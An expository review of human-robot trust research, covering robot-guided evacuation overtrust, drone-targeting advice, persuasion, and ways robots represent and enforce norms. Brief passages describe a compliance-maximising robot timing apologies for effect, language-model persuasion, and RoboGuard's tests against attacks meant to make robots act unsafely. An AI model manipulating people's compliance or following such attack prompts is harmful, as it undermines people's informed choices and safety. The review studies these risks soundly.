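People comply with robots much less on a screen. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports an online experiment in which a robot guided participants to a virtual meeting room before an emergency began. The robot then offered an exit to the right, while some participants saw a crowd running to the left. For some participants, one robot led the way to the exit. For others, several robots stood along the route, each pointing towards the next.

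| What the participant had seen | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed robots that pointed |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Robot's earlier mistake | 60% | 19% |
| Crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Both | Under 12% | 3% |

When the robot led the way, an earlier mistake reduced the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points, and the crowd reduced it by 30. If the two effects added up, 30% would have followed when both were present, but fewer than 12% did. A robot's past mistakes seem to matter more when people have someone else to follow. That may be why mistakes made no difference in the smoke-filled hallway, where the volunteers had only the robot to follow. The difference could also be because people in the simulation were sitting safely at a computer. Wagner says that attempts to confirm the simulation results with physical robots have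 had mixed success, and he wants real-world experiments to support any result from a simulation.

### The virtual fire

Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) covers a virtual reality study led by the University of California, Merced, in which nearly three in five participants followed a robot into danger. According to a Korean news report by 홍 (2026), *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, about 300 students entered a virtual copy of the laboratory, accurate down to a red stapler on the desk, and then faced a fire or a shooting. In the fire, a device around the neck gave off a smell of smoke and a heater blew warm air. In the shooting, they heard screams and breaking glass.

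In one study, a robot took two wrong turns and admitted both before an emergency began. It then announced the emergency and told participants to follow it. Fifty-nine per cent walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire. When the robot shut down and gave no guidance, everyone fled to safety or hid.

The 2016 experiment had no such comparison. Here, people evidently could find safety by themselves, so the robot's guidance did the harm. It remains unclear whether they followed the robot because they trusted it or because they thought the study required it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, describe how the laboratory tried to keep participants from assuming they had to follow the robot in an earlier version of the shooting scenario. Participants first toured a peaceful building, where the robot told them they could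 go anywhere and use any visible exit, and left them to explore. These precautions help, but participants may still think that a robot that has run the whole session speaks for the researchers.

People may also see virtual robots differently from physical ones. In interviews for *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), participants who had worked with a virtual robot treated it as a collaborator, while those who had worked with a physical one played down its autonomy. If people make the same distinction in fires, the 59% could be too high for a real building. The 95% in the physical experiment suggests otherwise, but those participants saw no flames.

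### Random advice about a target

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested robot advice without the movement, smoke and haste of the evacuation studies. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they had been right. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and the researchers had reminded participants that errors could kill children.

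| | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed the identification after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision about firing after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Changed the identification after agreement | 1.2% | 2.2% |

UC Merced announced in *Study* (2024) that about two-thirds of people had let the robot change their minds, but the figures are shares of disagreements rather than of people. The same person could change their mind in one trial but not in the next.

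It is less obvious that participants reasoned badly. Suppose a participant thinks they have a 55% chance of being right and the robot has a 70% chance, and the two disagree. Exactly one of them is right, so the probability that it is the participant is

0.55 × 0.30 / (0.55 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.70) = 0.34

and changing the answer makes sense. Online participants did in fact rate the robot's ability at the task above their own, at 3.78 out of 5 against 2.85. Their mistake was to believe that the robot was good at the task, and they had almost no means of finding out that it wasn't. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred a fault from a robot that disagreed half the time. But two independent observers who are each right 72% of the time disagree in 40% of trials, or about five in 12. A robot that answers at random disagrees in six. Nobody could reliably tell those apart.

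The robot's statement that it could be wrong was true but useless, because it applied equally to every answer. A confidence level for each answer, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, is more useful.

### Following a robot without trusting it

Wagner treats the percentage of people who follow a robot as a measure of their trust in it. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017), a study at a student dormitory, gives reason for caution. A robot outside a locked entrance asked passers-by to let it in, and 3 of 16 individuals and 10 of 14 groups did. According to Wagner's slides, the rate was around 80% when the robot had an excuse for being there.

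In interviews afterwards, 15 people said they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them (87%) had let it in anyway. Booth and colleagues found that these 15 were just as likely to let the robot in as people who had not thought of a bomb. The researchers define overtrust as an unfounded belief that a robot carries no risk and does not intend to deceive. The 13 did not fully hold that belief, so their behaviour is better described as advice-taking without trust. They may have been polite or curious, or thought a bomb too unlikely to justify an awkward refusal. Some may have thought of the bomb only when an interviewer raised security.

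The distinction affects the remedy. A warning about a robot's error rate might correct overtrust, but it would do little for someone who already suspects the robot and opens the door to avoid a confrontation. That person needs an easy way to refuse, such as a notice that only staff may admit robots. Likewise, if the office worker follows G1 because everyone else has left, G1 should not count this as confidence in its judgement when it estimates natural trust.

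### Does authority help?

Robinette and colleagues suspected that people saw their robot as an authority figure and were more likely to trust it under time pressure. Wagner later made this a design principle, arguing that an evacuation robot should have what police officers call command presence, with beacon lights and forceful gestures, and should not look childish.

In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (2021), Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat had a robot try to persuade people to change their answers in difficult attention and memory tasks. The robot acted as either a peer or an authority, and it controlled either monetary rewards or penalties. It was more persuasive as a peer than as an authority, and with rewards than with penalties. Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people may not have accepted the robot's authority as legitimate, may have found the robot domineering, or may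 have felt that it threatened their autonomy.

Part of the conflict comes from different uses of the word "authority." Saunderson and Nejat treat authority as a role backed by control over money. Wagner's command presence is mostly a manner of behaving, and the guide robot had no power to fine people. The label on its side also implied relevant knowledge, which makes it more like a fire warden than a boss.

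Differences in the task could explain much of the rest. In a memory task, the person already has an answer, and giving it up to a robot in charge means accepting both that they were wrong and that a machine outranks them. Someone who opens a door and finds smoke may have no plan to give up. The drone experiments fit this account. They also tested a person's own memory, but the robot acted as a partner and stressed that the decision was the participant's, and it changed the participant's answer in most disagreements.

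Holbrook and colleagues add evidence that competence matters more than rank. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to change their answers, which suggests that they believed it rather than deferred to it. However, participants gave these ratings after the task, so someone who had followed the robot nine times might have called it intelligent to justify doing so.

The task-based explanation is plausible, but these experiments do not test it. Every robot in the smoke-filled hallway carried the same label, so we can only guess that people followed because of the robot's authority. A proper test would compare a robot that gives orders with one that makes suggestions in the same evacuation. Until someone runs that test, G1 might reasonably give the office worker a firm instruction and make suggestions to the commander, who already has a plan and outranks G1.

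### Bodies, voices and groups

The results on embodiment also vary with the task. In the virtual emergencies, 69% followed a humanoid robot and 49% followed a less human one. In the drone experiments, a life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same humanoid projected on a screen. But Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people were more likely to obey a strange request, such as throwing books in the bin, when the robot was physically there.

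Holbrook and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of a robot's appearance and its conversation. Online participants changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid that talked and gestured, 68.9% with a box-shaped machine that made the same remarks, and 65.1% with an identical box that showed its verdict only as text. Talking made a small difference, and a human shape added nothing. They think this may depend on whether the robot seems suited to the task. A box with a camera looks suited to classifying images, but people might prefer a humanoid for reading somebody's intentions. Leading a person through a building is perhaps in between, since it requires a body that people can watch and follow.

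Expressiveness is risky if the robot then makes mistakes. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) found that errors made people more suspicious of a humanoid, especially when it was an expressive conversation partner. But Holbrook and colleagues cite a study in which a robot that reacted to its own error with humanlike emotion seemed more trustworthy than a neutral robot that made no error. Expressiveness may help if the robot uses it to acknowledge the mistake and hurt if it only raises expectations.

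Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) tested a simulated guide robot that sent people one way while a crowd went another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it gave an explanation, even an uninformative one. Designers therefore can't tell from compliance alone whether an explanation gives people a good reason to follow the robot.

Other people can make someone more or less likely to go along with a robot. In Wagner's experiment, the crowd drew people away from the robot, but at the dormitory, groups were much more willing than individuals to let the robot in. Perhaps one person in a group opened the door and nobody objected, or people felt safer together. The dormitory study, with 14 groups and 16 individuals, was too small to show which.

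### Two models of influence

Erel, Vázquez and colleagues (2024), in *RoSI*, set out a model of robot social influence meant to bring such results together. An older theory, the Media Equation, was that people respond to machines as they respond to one another. Erel and colleagues point to cases where this fails. For example, people feel pressure to agree with a group of humans who give an obviously wrong answer, but not with a group of robots that do the same. This need not contradict the drone results, because the right answer there was hard to remember.

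RoSI predicts how much a robot will influence a person from two factors:

- **Expectations.** Influence rises when the robot exceeds what the person expected of it and falls when it disappoints. If it merely surprises the person, nothing changes.
- **Belonging.** Influence is high when the person sees the robot as part of their own group, and also when they see it as part of a different group. It is low when they have no strong sense either way.

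Other factors, such as competence or human likeness, mostly work through these two. Suppose a delivery robot notices that a customer looks sad and asks whether everything is all right. This exceeds the customer's expectations, so the customer becomes more likely to take the robot's advice. If the robot keeps doing this, the customer comes to expect it and the effect fades.

RoSI predicts the size of a robot's influence but not its direction. If H, the borrowed robot, seems to the commander to belong to a rival agency, RoSI predicts that H will have a strong effect. It does not predict whether the commander will follow H's recommendation or deliberately do something else, as in the reverse psychology model.

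Some of the evacuation results fit RoSI. A mistake lowered the share of people who followed the virtual guide from 75% to 60%, as RoSI predicts for a robot that disappoints. The 2016 physical experiment can't test this prediction, because everyone followed both the efficient robot and the one that made mistakes, so the efficient robot couldn't do better. The virtual fire can't test it either, because it had no robot that made no mistakes for comparison.

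RoSI's weakness is that researchers who already know a result can easily assume expectations that fit it. If an expressive robot errs, it might disappoint people because they expected more of it, or exceed their expectations because it noticed its own mistake. The model could therefore explain both of the conflicting results on expressive robots. Erel and colleagues also say that cheating can exceed expectations. They checked the model against five published studies whose results were already known, which is a reasonable start but a weak test. A stronger test would measure people's expectations before they meet the robot and use them to predict what people will do.

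In the persuasion knowledge model, a model from marketing research that Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994, people facing a persuasion attempt draw on what they know about the topic, the persuader and persuasion tactics. When someone recognises a remark as a tactic, its meaning changes for them. For example, a customer who took a salesperson's compliment as friendliness may stop listening after realising that every customer gets one.

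The two models make different predictions about D's tone of voice. Suppose D normally speaks flatly, but one day it uses an urgent, worried voice to ask for approval to enter a room. RoSI predicts that D will have more influence if the commander is impressed that a drone can sound worried. The persuasion knowledge model predicts that D will have less if the commander knows that its designers added the voice to speed up approvals. The second model also suggests that knowing the robot was fallible protected the drone pilots so little because this general knowledge didn't help them judge a particular answer.

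### Robots that run on language models

The robots in these experiments worked from short scripts. A robot that uses a language model can answer objections and adapt its reasons to the listener, so it might be far more persuasive, but there is little direct evidence. In one small study from 2025, people complied in 22 of 36 persuasion attempts (61%) by such a robot. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 45% to 75%. Comparisons within so small a sample are even less reliable. Suppose 36 attempts were split evenly between two versions of a robot, and people complied with the first version 50% of the time. They would have to comply with the second about 90% of the time for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A finding of no significant difference between two styles of persuasion would therefore be very weak evidence that they work equally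 well.

The evidence from text is stronger. In 2026, researchers found that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans in written exchanges. This matters to robot designers because the same model can supply a robot's words, and a commander may read them as text on a tablet.

But it does not show that a robot would persuade its teammates better than a skilled human colleague would. A written exchange mainly tests persuasion through words. In the virtual fire, the robot said little more than that there was an emergency and people should follow it, and most did. Better arguments could hardly explain its influence, and the office worker wouldn't have time to hear them. A teammate can also check many claims soon afterwards. If D talks the commander into using the east stairwell and it turns out to be blocked, the commander will remember this the next time, however well D argued. Changing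 somebody's opinion also doesn't establish that they will act on it at some risk to themselves.

The result applies most directly to slow decisions, such as which floor to search after a break. In these cases, a language model could produce a convincing argument for a bad plan faster than a tired commander could find the flaw. A robot can also become more persuasive without becoming more trustworthy. For example, D may argue twice as well with a detector that is no better.

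### When influence becomes manipulation

One test of a robot's message is whether it still works when the listener knows why the robot chose it. Red lights usually pass, because they get the office worker's attention even when she knows that G1 flashes them for that purpose. Nayyar's uninformative explanations probably fail, since they work only while nobody notices that they contain no reason.

The timing of a robot's message can also fail the test. In other virtual evacuations, Wagner and colleagues had a robot make a mistake and then try to repair trust, for instance by promising to be a better guide next time. About 23% of people trusted the robot when it made its statement right after the mistake, compared with about 70% when it waited until it needed them to follow. A robot that learned to maximise compliance would therefore delay its apologies until people were deciding whether to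 follow it. An apology is appropriate at either time, but someone who knew the robot had delayed it for effect might well discount it.

A human shape is a harder case because it isn't a message. If designers choose a humanoid because more people will follow it, they gain influence without giving anyone a better reason to follow. But the shape may also make a robot easier to notice in smoke and its gestures easier to read. It is probably fairest to choose the shape people understand best, then test whether they can still refuse to follow the robot when it is wrong.

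Wagner defends deliberately persuasive robots. People often ignore alarms, and rescuers found some still at their desks six hours after the 1993 World Trade Center evacuation began. When a robot has information that a building is dangerous, people may die if it only politely suggests leaving. Wagner therefore considers it ethically acceptable for a robot to act as an authority figure and demand that people leave, assuming it is trying to save lives. But he thinks it is probably unethical for the robot to threaten people who refuse.

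This is a strong argument when the robot's information is correct, but good intentions don't guarantee that, and the same manner persuades people equally well when the robot is wrong. Wagner also notes that in 2001, announcements at the World Trade Center told people to return to their desks.

Suppose 70 of 100 people in a burning building would find a safe way out on their own, and a robot picks a safe exit in 90% of fires. Suppose also that 95 people follow the robot if it gives commands, and 50 if it makes suggestions.

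| | Safe if the robot is right | Safe if it is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 98.5 | 3.5 | 89 |
| Suggestions | 85 | 35 | 80 |

The commanding robot saves nine more people on average, so the case for persuasion holds. But when the robot is wrong, almost everyone follows it into the same mistake, including people who would otherwise have chosen independently. Its average advantage also depends on how well people do without its guidance. In the virtual emergencies, everyone whose robot shut down found safety, so persuasion by a fallible robot could only make things worse. Wagner's first principle is that nobody should deploy an evacuation robot unless its developer has shown that it will do no harm, and much of his case for giving robots authority depends on that condition.

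A robot can keep most of the benefit if it matches the force of its message to the strength of its evidence. Wagner wants evacuation robots to avoid long explanations, but a useful reason can be short. "The lobby ceiling is falling" takes about two seconds to say, and the office worker can check it by looking up. If G1 can see the ceiling coming down, it should tell her while blocking her way to the lobby with its arms out and its lights on. If it only saw a crack there ten minutes ago, it should tell her that, and she may reasonably decide the lobby is still the better way out.

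## How a robot represents and follows norms

A firefighter who learns the approval norm will fill in the details it leaves out: how sure to be that somebody is inside, whether approval for room 12 covers room 13, and what to do if the radio fails. G1's software can't do this, so a designer has to specify these details.

### Writing a norm for a machine

*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) defines a norm by its community, context, action, force and prevalence. Force measures how strongly community members demand the action of each other, from −1 for the strictest prohibition to +1 for the strictest requirement. Prevalence measures how far they comply. Queuing for coffee is a norm because people demand it of each other. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they don't demand that of each other, so it is only a preference.

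A mission needs more detail about when a norm starts, when it stops and what overrides it. In a fuller form, the team's two norms look like this:

| | Approval norm | Scan norm |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The robot believes that the room is occupied | The robot has not completed a full scan of the room |
| Action | Forbidden: entering the room | Forbidden: reporting the room cleared |
| Ends | When the commander approves entry to that room | When the scan is complete |
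| Deadline | None | None |
| Exception | Blank | Blank |
| Priority | Blank | Blank |

A prohibition must specify when it ends, but only an obligation needs a deadline, because a robot could otherwise postpone the required action forever without violating the norm. Neither of these norms is an obligation, so a robot that parked in the lobby and reported nothing would comply with both. The team could prevent this by adding an obligation to scan each room the commander assigns, and report the result, within ten minutes.

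The approval norm's trigger depends on what G1 believes, because G1 has only its beliefs to act on, and the designer has to choose how strong that belief must be. If G1 treats a room as occupied when the chance is 10%, it will interrupt the commander about many empty rooms. If it requires a 90% chance, it will drive without approval into rooms that are probably occupied.

A robot also needs to know which norms apply where. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library and a beach, and asked what one is supposed to do there (prescriptions) or not allowed to do (prohibitions). For each of eight places, they took the ten most common answers of each kind. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 came up for only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. A robot therefore needs a largely new list of things to do in each setting, while more of its prohibitions carry over.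 But when people respect prohibitions, the robot sees few violations to learn from, so somebody has to tell it what is prohibited.

### A filter in front of the motors

The simplest way to enforce a norm is to block any action that would break it. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe an "ethical governor" for armed robots. They named the governor after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out.

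1. It turns sensor data and mission information into statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It checks the proposed attack against every active prohibition from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether at least one obligation calls for the attack. If none does, it blocks the attack.
4. It searches the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that is likely to succeed with the least collateral damage.
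5. If a prohibition blocked the attack, it reports which one to the planning software and the human operator, so that they can change the plan.

The governor guarantees that no attack goes ahead if the statements from step 1 match a prohibition, but those statements may be false. Arkin and colleagues assume that robots will be able to identify targets accurately, though they concede that most systems at the time could not.

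The researchers tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The drone would have fired by default, but the governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. The test usefully shows that the parts work together, but the researchers supplied both the rule and the case that triggered it.

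The design suits weapons better than rescue robots because its fallback is to do nothing. A drone rarely causes a disaster by holding its fire, but someone may die if a rescue robot waits outside a room.

Arkin and colleagues also designed an "ethical adaptor" for attacks that the governor allows but that turn out badly. It keeps a number they call guilt, without suggesting that the robot feels anything. Guilt rises when an attack does more damage than the robot predicted, and it never falls during the mission unless an operator intervenes. As guilt passes a series of thresholds, the adaptor disables the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. A rescue team could use the same idea. If G1 enters a room it judged empty and finds somebody there, its software could require approval for every room from then on. That would limit the harm from a faulty sensor, which the governor cannot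 detect.

### Norms among the robot's goals

Some norms require a robot to act, but a filter can only stop it from acting. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) puts norms inside a belief-desire-intention agent, a program that keeps separate records of the information it treats as true, its goals and the plans it has started. Each norm has a condition, a label ("obligation" or "prohibition") and a target, which is either an action or a goal. One obligation requires the robot to greet a person at a sociable distance whom it hasn't greeted yet. A related prohibition keeps it from raising any topic before the greeting.

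SONAR collects sensor data every 0.2 seconds and turns it into beliefs. It then uses fuzzy rules, which work by degrees like the labels in CREDIT, to interpret the situation, for instance from how close a person is. The agent works out which norms apply, adds the goals they require, and chooses plans that no norm prohibits. If two plans compete, the choice can depend on the order in which the designer wrote the rules. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad wrote the norms so that they didn't conflict with each other.

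In a test of SONAR, 25 adults each talked with a Nao robot running the system and with the same robot running as a plain chatbot. On average, SONAR behaved as intended in 77% of attempts at five tasks, and most of its errors came from perception or crude triggers. For example, the robot was supposed to become deferential when a participant put on a captain's hat. It did so for all 25, but 11 times it also did so at the wrong moment, because its rule reacted to any captain's hat in view, including one lying on the table. G1 would make the equivalent mistake if it asked for approval because it saw an empty helmet.

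Participants enjoyed talking to the SONAR version more and rated its behaviour as more appropriate. According to the paper's abstract, they also trusted it more, but the results section reports no significant difference in trust. The norms may not fully explain the better ratings, since the SONAR version also started conversations and moved more expressively. The extra reasoning raised the average response time only from 1.53 to 1.87 seconds, although a few replies took much longer.

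SONAR offers no guarantee comparable to the governor's. It will follow a norm if its beliefs are right and the designer has ordered the rules sensibly.

### Planning ahead

Suppose the commander asks G1 for a close-up picture from inside a room at the far end of the building, and someone is in the room. A governor would let G1 drive all the way there and then stop it at the door. *Agency and Influence* (Jackson, 2022) describes a planner, which Jackson built with colleagues at the Colorado School of Mines, that would find the problem before G1 set off.

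The planner writes each norm as a context C that makes an action or state x forbidden, permitted or obligatory. It then turns the norm into a constraint on every step k of the plan:

C ⇒ forbidden(x) becomes: for every k, not (C_k and x_k)

C ⇒ obligated(x) becomes: for every k, not (C_k and not x_k)

A solver searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal and satisfies all the constraints. If no such sequence exists, the solver returns an "unsatisfiable core", a minimal set of goals, norms and action requirements that can't all hold at once. The robot could use this core to explain a refusal.

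Jackson and colleagues tested the planner with the command "report occupants" in four kinds of room. To obey, the robot had to make a noise, take a picture and then report. One norm forbade taking pictures in washrooms. The software recognised each room from laser scans and produced the three-step plan for every room except the washroom, where it detected that taking a picture would break the norm. The researchers used recorded scans and didn't have the robot carry out the plans, partly to avoid gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The test shows that the planner works correctly in a simple case, but not that a moving robot would keep to the plan.

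Every plan the planner returns is guaranteed to comply with the norms as written, so small details of the wording matter. The washroom norm rules out any step at which the robot is in the washroom and the record "did take a picture" is true. If that record persists after the picture, a robot that photographed the corridor could never enter the washroom afterwards, which is not what the norm was meant to do. The formula for obligations is also too strict for many duties. It requires x at every step where C holds, so it does not allow a deadline such as "within ten minutes".

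### Checking the orders before launch

The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots* is a project for drones, boats and submarines that may spend long periods far from their commander. If nobody can correct a vehicle during its mission, its orders have to be right before it leaves. The project aims to make commanders confident that the vehicle will follow both their orders and their prohibitions.

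In the method described in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, people first write the orders in a form that both they and the software can read. Software then tests the orders for logical coherence, and a simulation shows what the vehicle would do. The team repeats these steps until the orders are ready. Brutzman, Davis and colleagues point out in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Unmanned Systems* that checking the grammar of the orders isn't enough. For example, "Search room 12, and never enter or look into room 12" is grammatical but contradicts itself.

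*Sailor Overboard, 8 Phases* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019), for example, sets out orders for a vehicle that helps find a sailor who has fallen into the sea. The vehicle goes to the sailor's best known position, or searches if it has none, and stays with the sailor until recovery. The orders specify what the vehicle does after success, failure or an unexpected problem, with "Halt and await further orders" as the last resort.

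The researchers applied the method in simulation to four naval missions of increasing difficulty. The Naval Postgraduate School described field experiments as a later step. If the check succeeds, the orders don't contradict one another, but they may still not cover everything the vehicle will meet.

### When nobody answers the radio

G1 hears someone calling from room 9. Concrete blocks its radio, so it can't ask the commander for approval. The norms as they stand don't contradict each other, because the approval norm forbids entry and rescuing people is only a goal. All four methods would therefore keep G1 outside, but what it did there would depend on the method.

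The governor would block every attempt to enter and send the commander a report, which wouldn't arrive. SONAR would drop the plan to enter and look for another, such as talking to the survivor through the door, if the designer had supplied one. Jackson's planner would find that G1 can't be in room 9 without approval. But if its model also included the fact that the radio works near the stairwell, and its goals included getting approval, it could plan for G1 to drive there, ask and come back. Under the naval method, G1 would follow whatever branch the commander had authorised for lost contact. If there was none, it would halt and wait for orders, which couldn't reach it.

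Suppose the team has also adopted a duty for robots to go at once to any person they hear in distress. This contradicts the approval norm.

- The governor would still keep G1 outside, because it checks prohibitions first and never overrides them.
- SONAR's answer would depend on how the designer had ordered the rules, perhaps without this case in mind.
- Jackson's planner would find no acceptable plan for anything, even recharging, because standing still would break the duty and going in would break the approval norm.
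- The naval check could reveal the contradiction before launch, if the orders described a robot that hears a survivor and has no radio contact.

Malle and colleagues propose that a robot should weigh such norms and choose the action that violates the least total norm force. If the duty to help has a force of 0.9 and the approval norm −0.7, staying out violates the stronger norm, so G1 enters. If the approval norm has a force of −0.95, G1 stays out. A survivor's life might then depend on a difference of a few hundredths in a number from a survey. Malle and colleagues suggest that a robot could consult a supervisor before some of these trade-offs, but G1 has no supervisor here. They had not yet fully tested their model.

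It would be better for the commander to fill in the blank exception before the mission. Smoke coming from under the door is a good reason to go in, but lost contact alone is a poor one, because falling debris is just as dangerous to a survivor when the radio is dead. The exception might allow a robot to enter slowly if it hears a survivor, detects fire or gas, and can't reach the commander within two minutes even through D, and require it to stop if anything falls. All four methods could apply that rule with some adaptation, and the person responsible for the mission would have chosen the risk.

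### What a proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program has a property in every case within a model of the program and its surroundings, while tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try. In model checking, a common form of formal verification, software checks every state the model can reach for one that violates the property.

Suppose G1's decision to enter a room depends on four yes-or-no beliefs: whether the room is occupied, whether the commander has approved entry, whether the radio works and whether someone is calling for help. That makes 16 combinations, and a model checker can examine all of them, along with the ways G1 moves from one to another. It might find that G1 keeps the approval for room 12 when it drives on to room 13. It would then show the sequence of events that leads to the fault, so the designer could fix the program. The same principle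 applies to real programs, which have far more states.

After the fix, the checker can prove that G1 never chooses to enter a room it believes is occupied unless it believes it has approval. The proof doesn't guarantee that these beliefs are true. If G1's detector misses 5% of people, then in 200 rooms with one person each and no approval, G1 will wrongly treat about ten as empty and may drive in, and the proof will still be valid. The proof also doesn't cover a jammed wheel that carries G1 through the door, or whether the approval norm was wise.

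Jackson cites logicians who consider such proofs perhaps the best single tool for establishing trust in robots. That claim seems too strong. At a seminar recorded in *Ethics and Trust* (Fisher, List et al., 2019), the philosopher Andreas Matthias distinguished trust in a process from trust that a robot shares one's values. Certification can support the first but not the second. Even trust in the process requires more than a proof about decisions, because the commander also relies on the detector.

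### Constitutions for robots that use language models

Nobody can check a large language model this way, because it has too many possible inputs and no separate list of beliefs to inspect. Instead, designers often give it rules in ordinary language, sometimes called a constitution, and have it evaluate its proposed actions against them.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind released ASIMOV, a benchmark that tests whether models recognise undesirable robot behaviour, with cases drawn partly from hospital injury reports. They also had a model write constitutions from such cases and amend the rules to handle exceptions. Judgements made with the best of these constitutions matched human judgement 84.3% of the time, more often than those made with human-written constitutions or with none. The remaining disagreement, about one case in six, is far too high for a rule like the approval norm to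 depend on the model's judgement alone. It isn't an error rate for ordinary work, though, because the benchmark deliberately collects troublesome cases.

RoboGuard, also from 2025, combines written rules with the older formal methods. One language model translates general safety rules into precise constraints for the robot's surroundings, and a logical procedure then checks the plan that another language model has proposed. In tests with attacks meant to make the robot act unsafely, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from 92% to under 2.5%, without making it worse at safe tasks. The logical procedure applies the constraints the same way every time, however an attack is worded, but the translation can still be wrong, so it makes sense for a person to write the constraints for a short list of critical norms.

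### Objections to norm-compliant robots

All these methods assume that it is good for a robot to follow norms. Critics reply that a norm is only what a group expects of its members, and that groups have expected foolish and unjust things.

It is hard to decide whose norms a robot should follow. Designers may build in their own group's customs without noticing. For example, a receptionist robot that politely asks visitors to uncover their faces would offend some Muslim women. If experts choose the norms, the robot may impose their idea of what is good for people, for example by ignoring any order that contains a swear word. If users vote, 51% can overrule the other 49%, and majorities have supported racial segregation.

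These objections are strong against rules about manners but weaker against the approval norm, which is meant to prevent physical injury to a survivor. Even people who object to paternalism usually accept rules that stop one party from harming another. The norm is still somewhat paternalistic, because it lets the commander decide for a survivor who may be shouting for the robot to come in.

Critics also doubt that a robot can find out what people really think. Students in one well-known study drank heavily because each wrongly assumed that the others approved. A survey that asks what one is "supposed to do" would record such a norm as genuine. People may also follow a norm out of habit after openly rejecting it. For example, staff who believe in equality might still choose a masculine voice for a robot that gives orders. If every firefighter in the rescue team privately thought that approvals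 took too long, G1's perfect compliance would make the norm look more popular than it is. A partial remedy is to ask people anonymously whether they agree with a norm as well as whether it exists.

Norms also go out of date, as when many Europeans stopped shaking hands within weeks of the start of the pandemic. SONAR can adjust what counts as a "low" voice in a particular society, which Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested in simulation, but it doesn't learn new prohibitions or obligations. Malle and colleagues propose a method that would update the norms themselves from people's feedback. A robot that learns from behaviour alone can't easily tell whether someone is breaking a norm or trying to change it. If it relaxed the approval norm after watching H ignore it, it would be learning from a violation. For safety norms, setting a review date and naming a person with the authority to change the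 rule is safer than automatic learning.

The hardest objection to answer is that robots change the norms they follow. People who get used to giving voice assistants curt commands may become curt with each other. Similarly, if G1 asks for approval forty times an hour and the rooms are nearly always empty, the commander may start to approve every request without looking. G1 would still comply with the norm, but the norm would no longer protect anyone. The critics want designers to take such effects seriously, not to give up on norm-compliant robots. In this case, the team could raise the 10% threshold for treating a room as occupied so that G1 asks less often, but G1 would then enter more occupied rooms without asking.

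## What a robot says when a teammate breaks a norm

A firefighter radios G1 and tells it to report room 14 cleared, although G1 has scanned only half of the room. G1's software can block the report, but it must also select a reply to the firefighter. G1 could say only that it can't do that, ask whether the firefighter is sure, or announce on an open channel that the order was wrong. The choice matters beyond this one order because people learn how seriously a team takes a norm partly from how its members react when somebody breaks it.

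### When a robot does not object

Robots that take spoken orders usually ask a question when an order is ambiguous. *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) points out that the software tends to do this automatically, before any moral reasoning. A robot told to punch Sean might ask which Sean, which implies that it is willing to punch him, even if it would never punch anyone.

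They tested the effect online with 58 people, who watched videos of a humanoid robot in a laboratory. In one group's video, a man asked the robot to knock over a computer, and the robot asked whether he meant the one on the left or the right. In the other group's video, he asked it to inspect a computer, and it asked the same question. Before and after the video, participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer.

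Ratings rose more among participants who had heard the robot ask which computer to knock over than in the other group, by about one standard deviation (95% credible interval 0.49 to 1.60). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had heard the question would show the larger rise about 77% of the time. Participants also became more likely to think that the robot saw nothing wrong with knocking over a computer.

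This is the main evidence that a robot's failure to object can weaken a norm, but the robot in the video asked a question that sounded like consent rather than staying silent. The other group also never heard anyone ask for a computer to be knocked over, so the man's request alone might explain the rise, as Jackson and Williams acknowledge. A third group that saw the robot ignore the request would have tested silence directly. Silence could plausibly have a similar effect, since a firefighter who gives an improper order and hears no objection may assume that G1 accepts it. But the experiment doesn't establish this, and it measured people's opinions right after a video, not their behavior.

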